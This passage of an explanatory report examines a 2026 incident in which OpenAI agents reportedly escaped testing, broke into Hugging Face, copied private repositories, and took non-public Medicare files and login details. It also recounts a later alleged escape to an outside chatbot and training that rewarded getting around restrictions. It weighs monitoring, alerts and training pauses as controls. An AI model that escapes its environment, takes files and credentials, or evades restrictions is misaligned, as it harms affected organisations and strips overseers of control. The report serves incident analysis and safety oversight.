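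Wijk and colleagues also couldn't explain why so many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, after which the attack began to wind down. Hugging Face's defences may have ended the attack, or the runs may have stopped for an unrelated reason. The evidence therefore doesn't show how much anyone's intervention shortened the attack.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, in which automated systems examine a model's written reasoning and actions, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so the claim is weaker evidence of how well the system would detect something new. Alerts also have to lead to action, and the one on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, did not.

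METR has since asked for deeper investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, which could show why the agents behaved as they did. To learn why staff let the June test continue, investigators would also need to interview them and read what they wrote at the time.

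Some of this may come out in court. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping and that the attack followed from a culture that put growth before safety. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. If Bonta is right about the culture, better alarms would not have been enough, because staff would still have had reasons not to act on them. Sterz and colleagues would call this a lack of fitting intentions.

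The complaint says OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had made only 27 cases public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that this doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. Definitions of loss of control vary so widely that the number is hard to interpret without details of each case.

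Reuters reported in November that employees had told OpenAI's executives and board about concerns over internal security. According to Mediafax's account of the Reuters story, *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați*, these included overly broad access to internal documents and weak checks on some software tools. The concerns suggest that leaders knew of general weaknesses, but do not suggest that anyone had predicted an attack by the company's own agents.

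### The Medicare files

On 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to a statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this only in August. The agent, an experimental model in training, was tasked with finding how much public money the state of Victoria spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. SMARTmania reports that the agent downloaded internal files and login details but, according to OpenAI, did not reach patient records.

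OpenAI was running the training itself and could presumably have stopped it at any time, but it didn't know there was a reason to. On 27 June, by contrast, staff had an alarm, investigated it and decided against stopping. A more powerful off switch would not have helped in Australia, but an alert that reached someone prepared to act on it might have.

By August, it was at least six weeks too late to keep the agent out. OpenAI could still tell the Australian authorities, who could then change the login details and check their systems for damage. On 28 September, OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that it should have shared its first findings sooner. For part of that time, OpenAI had information that the authorities lacked, and without it they had no reason to use these interventions.

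The list of affected Australian bodies grew from four to five on 4 October, when the National Parks and Wildlife Service in New South Wales was added. The list may still be incomplete, because a search of old records finds only what the records contain and the searchers recognise. It is hard to say how much harm an earlier warning would have prevented, since that depends on whether anyone misused the files or login details in the meantime.

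### Pausing training

Pausing agents, like restoring an AI system from a clean backup, doesn't require diagnosing the problem, because stopping all agents that use tools also stops the misbehaving one.

OpenAI paused work several times after the attack. It shut down the research models in July, paused some reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models for two weeks in August, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios reported on 26 August that some model work was still on hold and that OpenAI had delayed the release of Astra, its next model.

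California's complaint alleges that there was another escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, when an agent got out of its test environment during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the allegation, OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened.

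If that is accurate, detection was much faster than in July, when agents were on the internet for eleven days before the alarm that led to their discovery, and the response was now the slow part. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, it aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes and expected them to pause the activity if they couldn't determine within another 30 whether the alarm was false. It was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered. It is unclear from the allegation whether the reviewers saw the alert late, were unsure what it meant or had trouble stopping the run, and each problem would need a different remedy.

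Later in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation in which its most capable models used tools. This left the agents no way to act on other systems, whether or not staff could predict their actions. The pause did not cover less capable models or work without tools.

Pauses set back a company whose business is building new models. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its stricter controls slowed research. Mediafax, citing one of Reuters' sources, reports that about a quarter of the engineers responsible for production systems moved to security work in August. Astra was also delayed. These setbacks give a company a reason to keep pauses short and narrow, but a narrow pause requires more knowledge because somebody has to decide which work is safe to continue.

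A pause could not undo what the agents had already done. They had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and the Medicare files had left Australia's systems. Unlike a stolen password, which can be replaced, a copied file can't be made private again. A pause also doesn't change what a model has learned. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, and models that learned to do this will retain that lesson when work resumes unless further training removes it or the company goes back to an earlier version.

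OpenAI said it would lift the September pause once stricter safeguards were ready. It will have to judge for itself when they are ready. It made the same kind of judgment on 7 July, when it resumed testing after fixing the weaknesses it knew about.
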